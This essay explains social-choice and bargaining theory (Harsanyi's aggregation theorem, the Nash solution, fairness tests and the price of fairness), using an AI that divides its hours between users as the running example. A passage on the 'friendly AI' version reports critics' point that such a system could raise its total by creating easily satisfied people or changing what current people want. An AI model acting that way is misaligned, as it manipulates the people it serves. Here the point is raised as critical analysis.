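Sen objected as early as 1976 that even if we accept the conditions and settle the weights, the result still isn't utilitarianism, and John Weymark later worked out the objection formally. Utilitarians want to add up people's welfare, or how well their lives go. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from a person's choices between lotteries and need not be proportional to her welfare. Fleurbaey and his co-editors illustrate this by supposing that each person's welfare is the cube of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The same group ranking is then given by a weighted sum of the cube roots of people's welfare, rather than of welfare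 itself.

This can greatly change how we describe the group's values. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total well-being as a pair in which one has 10 and the other has none, but the total utility is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. A group that adds these utilities gives priority to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

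The theorem requires the group to be as cautious about inequality between people as each of them should be about risk in their own life. If the square root is right, 5 units of well-being for certain are better for a person than a coin toss between 10 and nothing, and the same square root makes the equal division better than the unequal one.

Harsanyi dismissed Sen's objection because he thought Sen would use these utilities to represent people's interests in every policy choice and then refuse to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be moved by it. On her account, utilitarians before the 1940s had no precise idea of what made one gain in well-being twice as large as another. She compares them to people who sort boxes by which ones fit through a door. They can tell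 which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to its height, the area of a side or its volume. Choices between lotteries supply one reasonable way to make "twice as large" precise for gains in well-being, and the theorem supports utilitarianism in that sense. Broome had made a similar suggestion.

How good this reply is depends on whether other ways of measuring welfare are equally justified. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many years in a poor state of health would be as good as one year in a good state. If the answer is four, the poor state is worth a quarter of the good one. But this method assumes that a life is as good as the sum of its years. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list half a dozen such methods, and most of them assume something about as contestable. Taken as a substantive claim, the link between welfare and lotteries also implies, oddly, that betting all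 your well-being on a coin toss that doubles it or wipes it out would be exactly as good for you as not betting.

Both sides accept the weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as the group's ranking, and this agreement has more practical importance for an AI's designer than the dispute. An AI that added up well-being instead could choose an option that everyone it serves likes less. Suppose again that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, and that the AI maximises expected total well-being. It can give Ana and Ben 4 units each, or toss a fair coin that gives them both 10 units or both nothing. The AI chooses the toss, because the expected total is 10 rather than 8. Ana and Ben both prefer the certain 4 units, which give each of them a utility of 2, compared with an expected utility of about 1.6 from the toss.

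### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had already published a separate argument in 1953, which tries to supply the comparisons that the aggregation theorem leaves open. In it, an observer must choose a policy for society without knowing which member she will be. She has an equal chance of being each person, and if she turns out to be Ana, she will have Ana's tastes as well as Ana's circumstances. Harsanyi claimed that the policy she would choose is the morally best one.

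The argument assumes that the observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that, when she considers being Ana for certain, she ranks Ana's prospects exactly as Ana does (Harsanyi's principle of acceptance). With n people, any policy is then a lottery that gives her a 1/n chance of each person's life, so she picks the policy with the highest average utility. Comparing Ana's gain with Ben's becomes a question about the observer's own preferences between being Ana in one situation and being Ben in another, which the literature calls empathetic preferences.

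Equal chances do not guarantee equal weights, though. Suppose the observer assigns a utility of 0.4 to being Ana without the AI's help and 0.6 to being Ana with all 100 hours, but assigns 0.1 and 0.9 to the same two situations for Ben. On the observer's scale, an hour adds 0.002 to Ana's utility and 0.008 to Ben's, so she would give Ben all 100 hours. Another observer who reversed these judgements would give them all to Ana. The principle of acceptance doesn't settle which observer is right, because it only requires each observer to agree with Ana about Ana's options and with Ben about Ben's.

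John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but rejected expected utility in it. He argued that it would lead the observer to gamble with society's most basic institutions, and that people behind the veil of ignorance would instead protect the worst position they might end up in. Sen's objection applies to the observer argument too, since the observer's numbers also come from choices between lotteries. Harsanyi thought we learn more about the nature of morality from the observer argument, but that the aggregation theorem rests on much weaker philosophical assumptions.

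### The friendly-AI version

Writers on AI safety have applied the aggregation theorem almost unchanged to a "friendly AI", a very powerful system that is supposed to act for the good of humanity. They assume that every person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that everyone ranks at least one pair of options the same way. They conclude that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, or it will sometimes pick an option that everyone likes less.

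The assumption that there is a pair of outcomes everyone ranks the same way, one better and one worse, prevents the AI from having preferences of its own, even where everyone else is indifferent. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. Now add a small chance of the better outcome to A, and the same chance of the worse one to B. Everyone prefers the new A, but if the chance is small enough, the AI still picks the new B.

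Supporters of this argument use it against people who want the AI to value equality for its own sake. They say that equality matters because people are averse to risk, that people's utility functions already reflect this, and that an extra term for equality could make the AI act against everyone's preferences. The square-root example shows that the last claim is correct. The claim about risk aversion is weaker, because someone who is cautious about her own prospects may not care how her share compares with anyone else's.

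Critics have attacked most of the assumptions. People's preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as Allais's gambles show, so an AI would have to replace them with preferences that satisfy the axioms before it could add anything up. People and their preferences also change. An AI that adds up the utilities of whoever exists could raise its total by creating easily satisfied people or by changing what current people want. Critics also object that the theorem only shows that a bad choice is possible. It may be reasonable to accept a rule that sometimes picks an option everyone likes slightly less, in situations that rarely come up, if the rule gives us something else we value.

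Some critics accept unanimity but deny that the AI should obey independence. If six people want an indivisible slice of pie, rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fairer than giving it to any one of them, but an AI that obeys the axioms can't rank the roll above all six of its possible results. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made much the same criticism of Harsanyi's condition on the group's preferences.

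A different objection starts from what people would have without the AI. Imagine two agents, one who wants the universe filled with paperclips and one who wants it filled with staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that weighted them even slightly unequally would give one of them everything. The other's chance would fall from 30% to zero, so that agent would have good reason to oppose building the AI. With exactly equal weights, the AI is indifferent between all the ways of dividing the probability. The Nash solution gives each of them a 50% chance, because it measures gains from the 30% they already have. Any rule that leaves both agents at least as well off as they would be without the AI must choose a lottery rather than either certain outcome, which independence doesn't allow when the weights are unequal.

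Defenders of the weighted sum reply that people are not always entitled to what they would have without the AI. A kidnapper who enjoys holding someone captive would be worse off if the AI freed the victim, so a rule against making anyone worse off would forbid the AI from doing so.

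## Does the Nash product contain a hidden comparison?

An AI that uses the Nash solution can divide its hours between Ana and Ben without judging whether an hour does more good for one or the other. But any other division would have given one of them more and the other less. From the division it chose, an observer can work out how many of Ben's units the AI treated as equal to one of Ana's. If that rate is a comparison between people, the Nash solution has the same problem as the weighted sum, in a form that is harder to see.

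### Two rules that agree on one policy

We can always choose weights that make the Nash solution the best policy for a utilitarian and give everyone the same weighted gain. Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with the first proof, in 1959. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, turned the idea into a general test for solutions to games. An outcome passes only if some set of scaling factors for people's utilities makes it both efficient, with the largest possible total, and equitable, with the benefits shared fairly. For the Nash solution, these factors are the equalising weights, one divided by each person's gain.

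*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) proves this for any number of people, using the same step as Nash's proof. Suppose the Nash solution gives person i a gain of gᵢ, and weight that person's gains by 1/gᵢ. Everyone's weighted gain is then 1, so the total for n people is n. If some other policy had a larger total, mixing in a small chance of it would raise the Nash product, which is impossible because the Nash solution already maximizes it.

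The Nash solution also makes the smallest weighted gain as large as possible. If another policy gave everyone a weighted gain of at least 1 and someone more than 1, the total would exceed n, which is the maximum.

The converse is also true. Suppose that, under some set of weights, a policy has the largest total weighted gain and gives everyone the same weighted gain, which we can set to 1. Every other policy then has an average weighted gain of at most 1. The geometric mean of positive numbers is never greater than their average, so the product of the weighted gains under any other policy is also at most 1. The weights multiply every policy's product by the same factor, so the first policy also has the largest product of unweighted gains, which makes it the Nash solution.

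Garrabrant originally claimed too much here, and corrected the post after Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether he had shown uniqueness. The policy must also give everyone the same weighted gain, because otherwise it can maximise both the weighted sum and the smallest weighted gain without being the Nash solution. Suppose Ana can gain up to 1 whatever happens to the others, while Ben's gain b and Cleo's gain c must satisfy b² + c² ≤ 1. The Nash solution gives Ben and Cleo about 0.71 each. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, however, the policy that gives Ana 1, Ben 0.6 and Cleo 0.8 has the largest weighted sum. It also has the largest possible minimum, since Ana's weighted gain of 0.1 is the smallest and cannot be raised.

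Adding up utilities from behind a veil of ignorance and protecting the worst-off person both require knowing the scale of each person's utility. The first also requires the probability of being each person, and the second requires each person's zero point. Garrabrant thinks we have some idea of how to find the probabilities and the zero points, but not the scales. He sees the theorem as a way to find them, because requiring the two approaches to recommend the same policy determines the scales.

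### What sets the rate

When Ana and Ben each get 50 hours, the equalising weights are 1/50 for Ana and 1/150 for Ben, so one of Ana's units counts as much as three of Ben's. Since an hour is worth 1 unit to Ana and 3 to Ben, these weights make an hour count the same for both. Every division of the 100 hours then has a weighted total of 2, but only the even split gives them equal weighted gains.

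The rate depends on what the AI can do. Suppose Ben gets 3 units per hour because the AI finishes three reports an hour for him, each worth 1 unit. If a software change halves the AI's speed on his reports, an hour is worth only 1.5 units to him. The Nash solution still gives each of them 50 hours, so Ben gains 75 units, and one of Ana's units now counts as 1.5 of his. Each of his units therefore counts for twice as much against Ana's as before, even though a finished report is worth the same to him and he would make the same choices between lotteries over reports.

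Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, imagine two people dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to whoever holds it. If the chips become worth two cents to the second player, any scale-invariant rule must divide them the same way as before. The usual argument for scale invariance is that expressing someone's utilities in another unit should not change the outcome. That argument does not cover this case, because the second player really does get more money from each chip.

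Rachmilevitch defends this consequence as a principle of justice. He suggests reading utility as willingness to pay, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Scale invariance then means that your share doesn't depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs, so you can't take advantage of someone who would pay little. It also means that if each person might lose their share afterwards, the other person's chance of losing theirs doesn't affect how much you get. Those principles are reasonable for dividing chips but less attractive when an AI is dividing help, because we might want it to give more hours to someone who would benefit more from each one.

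### Attitudes to risk

Ben's attitude to risk changes the rate too. If his utility is the square root of his hours, the Nash solution gives him 33.3 hours and Ana 66.7. At the even split, moving an hour from him to Ana lowers his utility by about 1% and raises hers by 2%, so the product of their utilities increases.

In 1981, Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler gave one of the first formal proofs that being more averse to every risk weakens a bargainer. But *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) showed that someone can be more cautious about almost every lottery and still get more out of every opponent, if the exceptions are lotteries that might end in no deal or something nearly as bad. So under the Nash solution, Ben's share depends on how he feels about gambles that could leave him with almost nothing, even though the AI gives him his 33.3 hours for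 certain.

Volij and Winter find this hard to interpret, because the agreement involves no risk. They point out that expected utility theory uses the same curve to describe both someone's attitude to risk and the value they place on having more. Ben's square root could mean that he dislikes gambling, or that his fortieth hour is worth less to him than his tenth. Volij and Winter also tried Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, which separates the two and doesn't include the usual independence axiom. Under Yaari's theory, if two risk-averse people divide a sum of money by the Nash solution, making one of them more risk-averse doesn't change the shares.

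Being cautious can also get someone a better deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave someone worse off than having no deal. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 25 hours of help, which they can stake on a joint project with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, they get their hours back and another 200 to divide. If it fails, they lose what they staked. If both care only about their expected hours, the Nash solution gives each of them 100 of the 200. But if Ben's utility is the square root of his hours, he gets about 123, because he needs more compensation for the risk of losing his 25.

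The disagreement point also affects the rate. In the original problem with a cautious Ben, one of his units counts as about 11.5 of Ana's. If Ana could get 40 hours of help elsewhere without a deal, the Nash solution would give her 80 hours and him 20. One of his units would then count as about 8.9 of hers, even though their preferences and the AI's 100 hours would be unchanged.

### How the reference point gets around Arrow's theorem

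Another argument for a hidden comparison starts from social choice theory. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and meet three conditions. The procedure must follow unanimous preferences, no one person may dictate the result, and the group ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. It may seem that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities would help because they contain more information than rankings.

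Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utility numbers don't get around Arrow's theorem unless we can also compare people's utilities. Suppose Ana assigns 10 to plan X and 9 to plan Y, and Ben assigns 2 to X and 8 to Y. Ben's larger gap doesn't show that he cares more about the choice, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. We can multiply Ana's numbers by 1,000 and subtract 9,000, which gives 1,000 for X and 0 for Y. Rescaling can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. So if we may look only at X and Y, and can't compare the two scales, we know only that Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y. Arrow started with the same information, so his theorem still applies.

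A third outcome lets us measure strength of preference. Changing Ana's utility scale does not change the ratio of how much better X is than Y for her to how much better Y is than the third outcome. The Nash solution uses the disagreement point as its third outcome. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, describes the key property of a reference outcome as allowing us to compare utilities across outcomes. He follows John Conley and colleagues in treating this as the crucial difference between bargaining theory and social choice theory.

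The Nash product gets around Arrow's theorem by dropping the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how people feel about those two. Suppose Ana and Ben care only about their expected hours. Plan X gives Ana 60 hours and Ben 40, and plan Y gives them 50 each. If both would have zero hours without a deal, the products are 2,400 for X and 2,500 for Y. If Ana would instead have 40 hours without a deal, the products are 800 and 500, so the ranking reverses, although Ana and Ben still feel the same way about X and Y. The weighted sum keeps the condition but requires a common unit for measuring different people's utilities.

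A reference point therefore doesn't have to involve comparing people, but someone has to choose it. Vartiainen notes that there are many ways to pick a reference point from the available options, and that each gives a different solution. He proposes choosing the solution and the reference point together, as the pair of feasible outcomes that gives the largest Nash product. He was thinking of cases where it isn't clear what disagreement would mean, such as two roommates who must go on living together even if they can't agree on house rules.

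### Is the rate a judgement about welfare?

Supporters of the Nash solution can say that the rate is an output of the calculation, not an input. Shapley describes comparisons between people in this way in the 1988 printing of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, calling them a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that plays an important but sometimes hidden role in theories of bargaining. The examples above support this, since the rate changed when the AI slowed down, when Ben became more cautious and when Ana found help elsewhere. None of these would change a belief about how much a unit of Ben's utility matters. Harsanyi's weights stay the same from one decision to the next, so it makes more sense to read them as a view about how much each person's gains count.

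So the Nash solution isn't circular, but that doesn't make its rate a good one to act on. If an hour really does three times as much good for Ben, an AI that splits the week evenly makes the same choice as a utilitarian who wrongly thinks an hour does equal good for both and breaks ties in favour of equality. The AI's lack of a belief on the subject doesn't help Ben. Shapley's explanation of how the comparisons arise also fits real bargaining better than it fits an AI's calculation. He says that bargainers have to decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it", which they show by what they are willing to risk, but they risk nothing when an AI calculates the result from their utility functions.

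Mariotti offers a better defence in *Fair Bargains*. He accepts that comparisons between people are meaningful, but thinks we may be unable to make them in practice. If an arbitrator knew that playing the trumpet gives one neighbour twice as much utility as playing the drums gives another, he should use this to decide how much each may play. Without that knowledge, he should at least choose an outcome that wouldn't look unfair if he found out.

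Mariotti's test of fairness comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes and from Sen. An outcome fails if some other available outcome would be better for everyone after people swap places. The test is impartial because it ignores who ends up in which position. It is also weak, because both the utilitarian and the equal-gains rules pass it if we know how people's units compare.

To see how the test works, suppose a scale-invariant rule gives Ana 80 hours and Ben 20. If an hour is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben, they gain 80 and 40. An even split would have given them 50 and 100. Swapping those gains gives 100 and 50, which is better than 80 and 40 in both positions. The rule can't correct for this, because it must choose the same hours whatever an hour is worth to Ben.

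We can do the same with any division other than the even split. Suppose the rule gives Ana x hours and Ben y, and an hour is worth a times as much to Ben as to Ana. The rule's choice fails the test if 50a is greater than x and 50 is greater than ay, which means a lies between x/50 and 50/y. Such a value exists exactly when xy is less than 2,500, the largest product available. So every division except the Nash solution fails for some value of a. The Nash solution never fails, because swapping places doesn't change the product, so an outcome that beat it in both positions would need a product larger than the maximum.

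Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always passes the test, for any number of people. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is also scale-invariant but sometimes fails. When Ana can use only 60 hours, it gives her 37.5 and Ben 62.5. The even split beats that division if an hour is worth 0.78 times as much to Ben as to Ana. Mariotti's proof doesn't need independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also works if the AI has a short list of policies and can't randomise, although several policies may then tie for the largest product.

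For two people, Rachmilevitch reports another guarantee for an arbitrator who doesn't know the true scale. Among continuous, scale-invariant rules, only the Nash solution always gives each person at least the smaller of what they would get from the utilitarian and equal-gains rules. If Ben's hour really counts as 3, the utilitarian rule gives Ana 0 hours and Ben 100, while the equal-gains rule gives Ana 75 and Ben 25. The even split satisfies the guarantee because Ana gets at least 0 hours and Ben gets at least 25. With three or more people, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee this.

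Both results are most useful when the arbitrator knows nothing about how people's units compare. If the AI's designers are confident that an hour does between two and four times as much good for Ben as for Ana, they have no reason to protect Ana and Ben against the possibility that it does half as much. By Mariotti's account, they should use what they know. His test also measures everyone's utility from the disagreement point, so it treats people with equal gains as equally well off, even if one was much better off to begin with.

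### What the utility numbers leave out

Mariotti limits his conclusion to cases where we can decide fairly from utility information alone. In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986) and later work, the economist John Roemer doubted that utility information is enough for questions of justice. As we saw with the feasible set, bargaining theory treats problems with the same utilities as the same problem. Roemer objects that this ignores what people are dividing and any other facts about them.

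de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, shows how much this assumption hides by describing very different problems with the same feasible set of utilities. In one, two people who don't mind risk divide $4, and the Nash solution gives them $2 each. In another, the first person could get as much as $16 and the second at most $4. The Nash solution is then equivalent to a coin toss that pays one of them their maximum, which is worth $8 on average to the first and $2 to the second. If the first person becomes risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of their money, they get $4 for certain and the second gets $2. In a further problem, the two people share four apples and four bananas, and the Nash solution can give each of them two of each fruit. Nash's symmetry axiom applies to all of these problems, but only in the first are the two people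 obviously in the same position.

De Clippel also derives the Nash solution without assuming that only utilities matter. He restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods and preferences, and requires that people's preferences between unavailable options not affect the solution. For two people who care only about their own share, these conditions (with a few technical ones) again lead to the Nash product. So a designer who accepts these conditions has a reason to use only utility numbers.

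But one consequence of these conditions makes Roemer's complaint easier to see. Suppose the AI has time for only one task, either Ana's or Ben's, and neither benefits from the other's task. The Nash solution gives each of them a 50% chance whatever the tasks are, even if Ana needs help arranging urgent medical treatment and Ben wants help choosing a restaurant.

In his later book on distributive justice, Roemer asked what happens when the theory includes information about goods, such as whether a food is essential for nutrition or just nice to eat. According to *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, the Nash solution is no longer unique once there is richer information about utilities. Roemer concluded that no small set of clear and appealing axioms would then lead to a single rule.

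In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon agreed with Roemer's criticisms of bargaining theory as an approach to distributive justice, but argued that Roemer's axioms don't commit us to as extreme a focus on welfare as Roemer thought.

Part of the complaint applies to both rules, since the weighted sum also ignores facts that don't affect anyone's utility, such as whether the AI's operator promised Ben the hour. But the weighted sum can reflect the difference between medical treatment and a restaurant booking if someone can say how much more the treatment matters to Ana than the booking does to Ben. The Nash solution gives the same answer with or without that comparison.

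## How much total welfare does the Nash product give up?

Utilitarians object that the Nash solution wastes welfare. In the original problem, its even split gives up a third of the maximum total if Ben's hour counts as 3, nothing if it counts as 1, and a quarter if it counts as ½ (75 instead of 100).

The size of the loss therefore depends on how Ana's units compare with Ben's. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how they compare can reply that "a third of the total" only describes a choice of units, and that the critic has assumed a comparison the defender of the Nash solution doubts.

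The reply is less useful to someone like Mariotti, who accepts that comparisons are meaningful but thinks we often can't make them. For him the loss is real, even if we don't know how large it is. Some problems also come with a common unit. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the example of kidney transplants, where planners usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Multiplying one patient's figures by ten would misstate how long he will live. For the rest of this section, we assume units like these.

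### Dividing hours among many people

The loss can be much larger than a third when the AI serves more people. Suppose it divides its hours among n people, and an hour is worth M to one of them and 1 to each of the others. The Nash solution ignores M and gives everyone the same number of hours. The average hour is then worth (M + n − 1)/n, while the utilitarian rule gives every hour to the person who gains M from it. The share of the total that the Nash solution gives up is

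1 − (M + n − 1)/(nM) = (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/M).

With two people and M = 3, the loss is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. With ten people and M = 100, it is 89%. As M grows, the loss approaches 1 − 1/n, because the person who gains most from the AI gets only 1/n of its time and the others' gains add little to the total.

### What the loss buys

In return, the Nash solution guarantees each of the n people at least 1/n of their best attainable gain, meaning the most they could get from any policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The proof uses the equalising weights, which divide each person's gain by their gain at the Nash solution. With these weights, no policy has a total above n. Suppose Ana gains g at the Nash solution and L, her best attainable gain, under some other policy. Nobody else's gain is negative under that policy, so her own term, L/g, is at most n, and g is at least L/n.

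Everyone therefore does at least as well as they would by drawing lots, with the winner getting their favourite policy and the others getting nothing. You can check this for each person separately by comparing their gain with their own best gain. The utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee this minimum, and in the original problem it leaves Ana with nothing.

In 1981, Joel Sobel formulated the two-person version of this guarantee, in which each person gets at least half of their best gain. Hervé Moulin and Geoffroy de Clippel later showed that it characterises the Nash solution when combined with other standard conditions. The guarantee alone doesn't single out the Nash solution, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also satisfies it. Drawing lots already gives everyone 1/n of their best gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes the fraction everyone gets as large as possible.

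Because of this guarantee, the Nash solution achieves at least 1/n of the sum of everyone's best gains, and no policy can achieve more than that sum. It therefore gives up at most 1 − 1/n of the maximum total, whatever the feasible set. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that this limit is exact, and that the loss can approach it when one person's best gain is much larger than everyone else's.

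The same work gives a formula for the largest possible loss, given each person's best gain. If Ben's best gain is 300 and Ana's is 100, the Nash solution loses at most a third, whatever the feasible set. The limit for the ten-person example is 89%. Dividing hours reaches the limit in both examples.

Whether the floor justifies the lost welfare depends on what the numbers represent. In the ten-person example with 100 hours, the even split gives nine people 10 hours each that they would not otherwise have had, which adds 90 units to the total. The tenth person loses those 90 hours, which were worth 9,000 units. If the units are life-years, the even split is hard to defend. It is easier to defend if the person with M = 100 simply reports larger numbers than everyone else.

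### When everyone's best gain is equal

The loss is smaller if everyone's best gain is the same size. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis studied this case in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). They defined the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total that a fair rule gives up. They assumed that the feasible set is convex and contains its own boundary, that everyone gets zero at the disagreement point, and that each person's best gain is 1. For the Nash solution, which engineers who divide bandwidth call proportional fairness, they proved that the price is at most

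1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

This is 8.6% for two people and 81% for 100.

The loss can reach 81%, as in the following example. Suppose an AI has 100 hours to spend on 100 people's projects. Ten of the projects take 10 hours each, the other ninety take 100 hours each, and a person's utility is the fraction of their project that the AI finishes. The Nash solution gives everyone one hour. Ten people then have a tenth of their project done and ninety have a hundredth, for a total utility of 1.9. Under the utilitarian rule, the AI finishes the ten short projects, for a total of 10, and does no work on the other ninety.

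The proof that no case is worse takes only a few steps. Let gᵢ be person i's gain at the Nash solution, uᵢ their gain under the utilitarian rule, and T the total of the uᵢ. We know that the sum of uᵢ/gᵢ is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T² is at most the sum of uᵢ/gᵢ times the sum of uᵢgᵢ, so

Σ uᵢgᵢ ≥ T²/n.

Each gᵢ is also at least 1/n, and no uᵢ is above 1, so

Σ (1 − uᵢ)gᵢ ≥ (n − T)/n.

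Adding these two lines gives a Nash total of at least (T² − T + n)/n. As a share of T, this is (T + n/T − 1)/n, which is smallest when T = √n, so the bound is (2√n − 1)/n.

In the worst case, the utilitarian rule fully satisfies √n people, like the ten people with short projects. If √n is not a whole number, the true limit on the loss is a little lower. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the exact limit for every n, which is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, for two people. Suppose Ana's project takes 73 hours and Ben's takes 100, and the AI has 100 hours. An even split finishes 68% of Ana's project and 50% of Ben's, for a total of 1.18. The utilitarian rule finishes all of Ana's and 27% of Ben's, for a total of 1.27.

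The table compares these limits with those for a rule that maximizes the smallest gain. For two people whose largest possible gains are equal, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

| People | Largest loss, Nash | Largest loss, largest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

These are worst cases, and the loss in a particular problem can be much smaller. Hasankhani and Khademi's 2022 study of the American heart transplant system also found that the Nash product gave up less total welfare than the largest-minimum rule.

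The 6.7% limit assumes that everyone's best possible gain is equal. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* says this assumption is appropriate when utilities only represent preferences, since they can then be rescaled freely. But rescaling changes the total, so a defender of the Nash solution who says that at most 6.7% of total welfare is lost must accept that Ana's best outcome does as much good for her as Ben's does for him. That is a comparison between people, and where it is false, the limit for two people is 50%.

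### A compromise that leans towards the sum

The guarantee that Rachmilevitch reports for two people holds because the Nash solution always lies between the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions. Suppose Ana gains less than Ben at the Nash solution. Her units then have the larger equalising weight, so any policy that gives her one more unit takes more than one from Ben. Every policy that is better for Ana therefore has a lower total, and the utilitarian solution can't give her more than the Nash solution does. The equal-gains solution does give her more, because she is behind.

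Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, asked whether the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian rule or the equal-gains rule. If the Nash solution gives both people equal gains, it also has the largest total, because the equalising weights are then equal. But it can have the largest total without giving equal gains. In the earlier case where a plan giving Ana 100 and Ben 70 becomes available, the Nash solution and the utilitarian rule both choose that plan, while the equal-gains rule would give each of them about 77.

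Rachmilevitch also proves that the Nash solution always lies between the utilitarian rule and a rule that maximises half the total gain plus half the smaller gain. If Ana is ahead, Ben's gain appears in both halves and Ana's only in the total, so this half-and-half rule counts one unit of Ben's gain as two of Ana's. If each person's best possible gain is 1, the Nash solution gives each of them between ½ and 1, so it never counts a unit for the worse-off person as more than two for the other.

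Rachmilevitch suggests that this should reassure a utilitarian, because none of Nash's axioms is utilitarian and yet the solution's total is never far from the largest possible. But this depends on everyone having the same best possible gain. His example of what goes wrong when those gains differ has the same structure as the original problem with Ana and Ben, where the utilitarian rule and the half-and-half rule both give Ben all 100 hours and the Nash solution gives him 50.

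His results also cover only two people. With n people, the floor is 1/n instead of ½, so the Nash solution can give one person's unit up to n times the weight of another's. In the example with 100 projects, a unit for someone with a long project gets ten times the weight of a unit for someone with a short one.

### Compensation can shrink the loss

The Nash solution gives up a third of the total in the original problem because the only way to help Ana is to take hours from Ben. Suppose Ben can also do favours for her, giving up one unit for each unit she gains. The Nash solution then gives Ben all 100 hours, and he gives up 150 of his 300 units so that Ana gains 150, which keeps the total at 300. If he must give up two units for each unit she gains, he still gets all the hours and gives up 150 units, but Ana gains only 75. The total is then 225, a loss of 25%.

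Rachmilevitch illustrates compensation with a university administrator who has one job vacancy and two departments that want it. She can give the post to one department and favour the other in later decisions, though such transfers are neither easy nor free. He shows that an egalitarian who can make costly transfers afterwards should start from a policy between the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions, and that every policy in that range is the right starting point for some cost of transfers. This makes the whole range reasonable but doesn't favour the Nash solution over anything else in it.

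So before accepting a large loss, an AI's designer should check whether the feasible set leaves out ways for people to compensate each other.

### One setting for the whole range

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat the choice between these rules as the choice of one number, α, which measures aversion to inequality. With gains measured from the disagreement point, the rule maximises the sum of

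uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α).

When α is 0, the rule maximises the sum of gains. It becomes the Nash product as α approaches 1, and it maximises the smallest gain as α grows without limit. An extra unit for someone whose gain is u adds u^(−α) to the score. At α = 1, a unit for someone with a third of Ben's gain counts three times as much as one for Ben, and at α = 2 it counts nine times as much.

The table shows what happens in the original problem, where Ben's hour counts as 3.

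| α | Ana's hours | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| ½ | 25 | 25 | 225 | 250 | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 63 | 63 | 110 | 173 | 42% |
| no limit | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |

If each hour benefits Ben a times as much as it benefits Ana, the ratio of Ana's hours to Ben's is a^(1 − 1/α). The person who gains more from each hour gets more hours when α is below 1 and fewer when α is above 1. The ratio is independent of a only at α = 1, which is the Nash product, so a designer without comparable units can use the Nash product but no other rule in this family. If she has comparable units, she can use the whole family, and scale invariance no longer gives her a reason to choose α = 1.

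Bertsimas and colleagues calculated the worst-case losses as the number of people, n, grows, again assuming that everyone has the same best possible gain. The share of the largest possible total that remains shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). The smallest individual gain, as a share of the highest possible minimum gain, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). For the Nash product (α = 1), these rates are 1/√n and 1/n. With 100 people, and ignoring constant factors, moving from α = 1 to α = 2 lowers the share of the total from about 1/10 to 1/22 and raises the share of the minimum from 1/100 to 1/10.

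They recommend that managers set α as a long-term policy instead of adjusting it for each problem. In their example of air traffic control, the airlines have strongly competing interests and would be unlikely to accept a balance that changed from case to case. The same reasoning applies to an AI with many users, since anyone who could get α changed for a particular decision would have an incentive to try.

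## What happens to people with very intense preferences?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a "utility monster", which gains enormously more from any sacrifice by other people than those people lose. Nozick considered this a problem for utilitarianism because the theory seems to require that we all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

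Ben is a small utility monster. In the original problem, each of his hours counts as 3 and each of Ana's as 1, so maximizing the sum gives him the whole week. It would do the same if his hours counted as 1.01, because each extra hour is worth as much to him as the one before. With diminishing returns, his preferences must be much more intense for him to get nearly everything. If Ana's utility is the square root of her hours and Ben's is three times the square root of his, maximizing the sum gives Ben 90 hours and Ana 10. If we replace the 3 with 1,000, Ana gets less than half a second.

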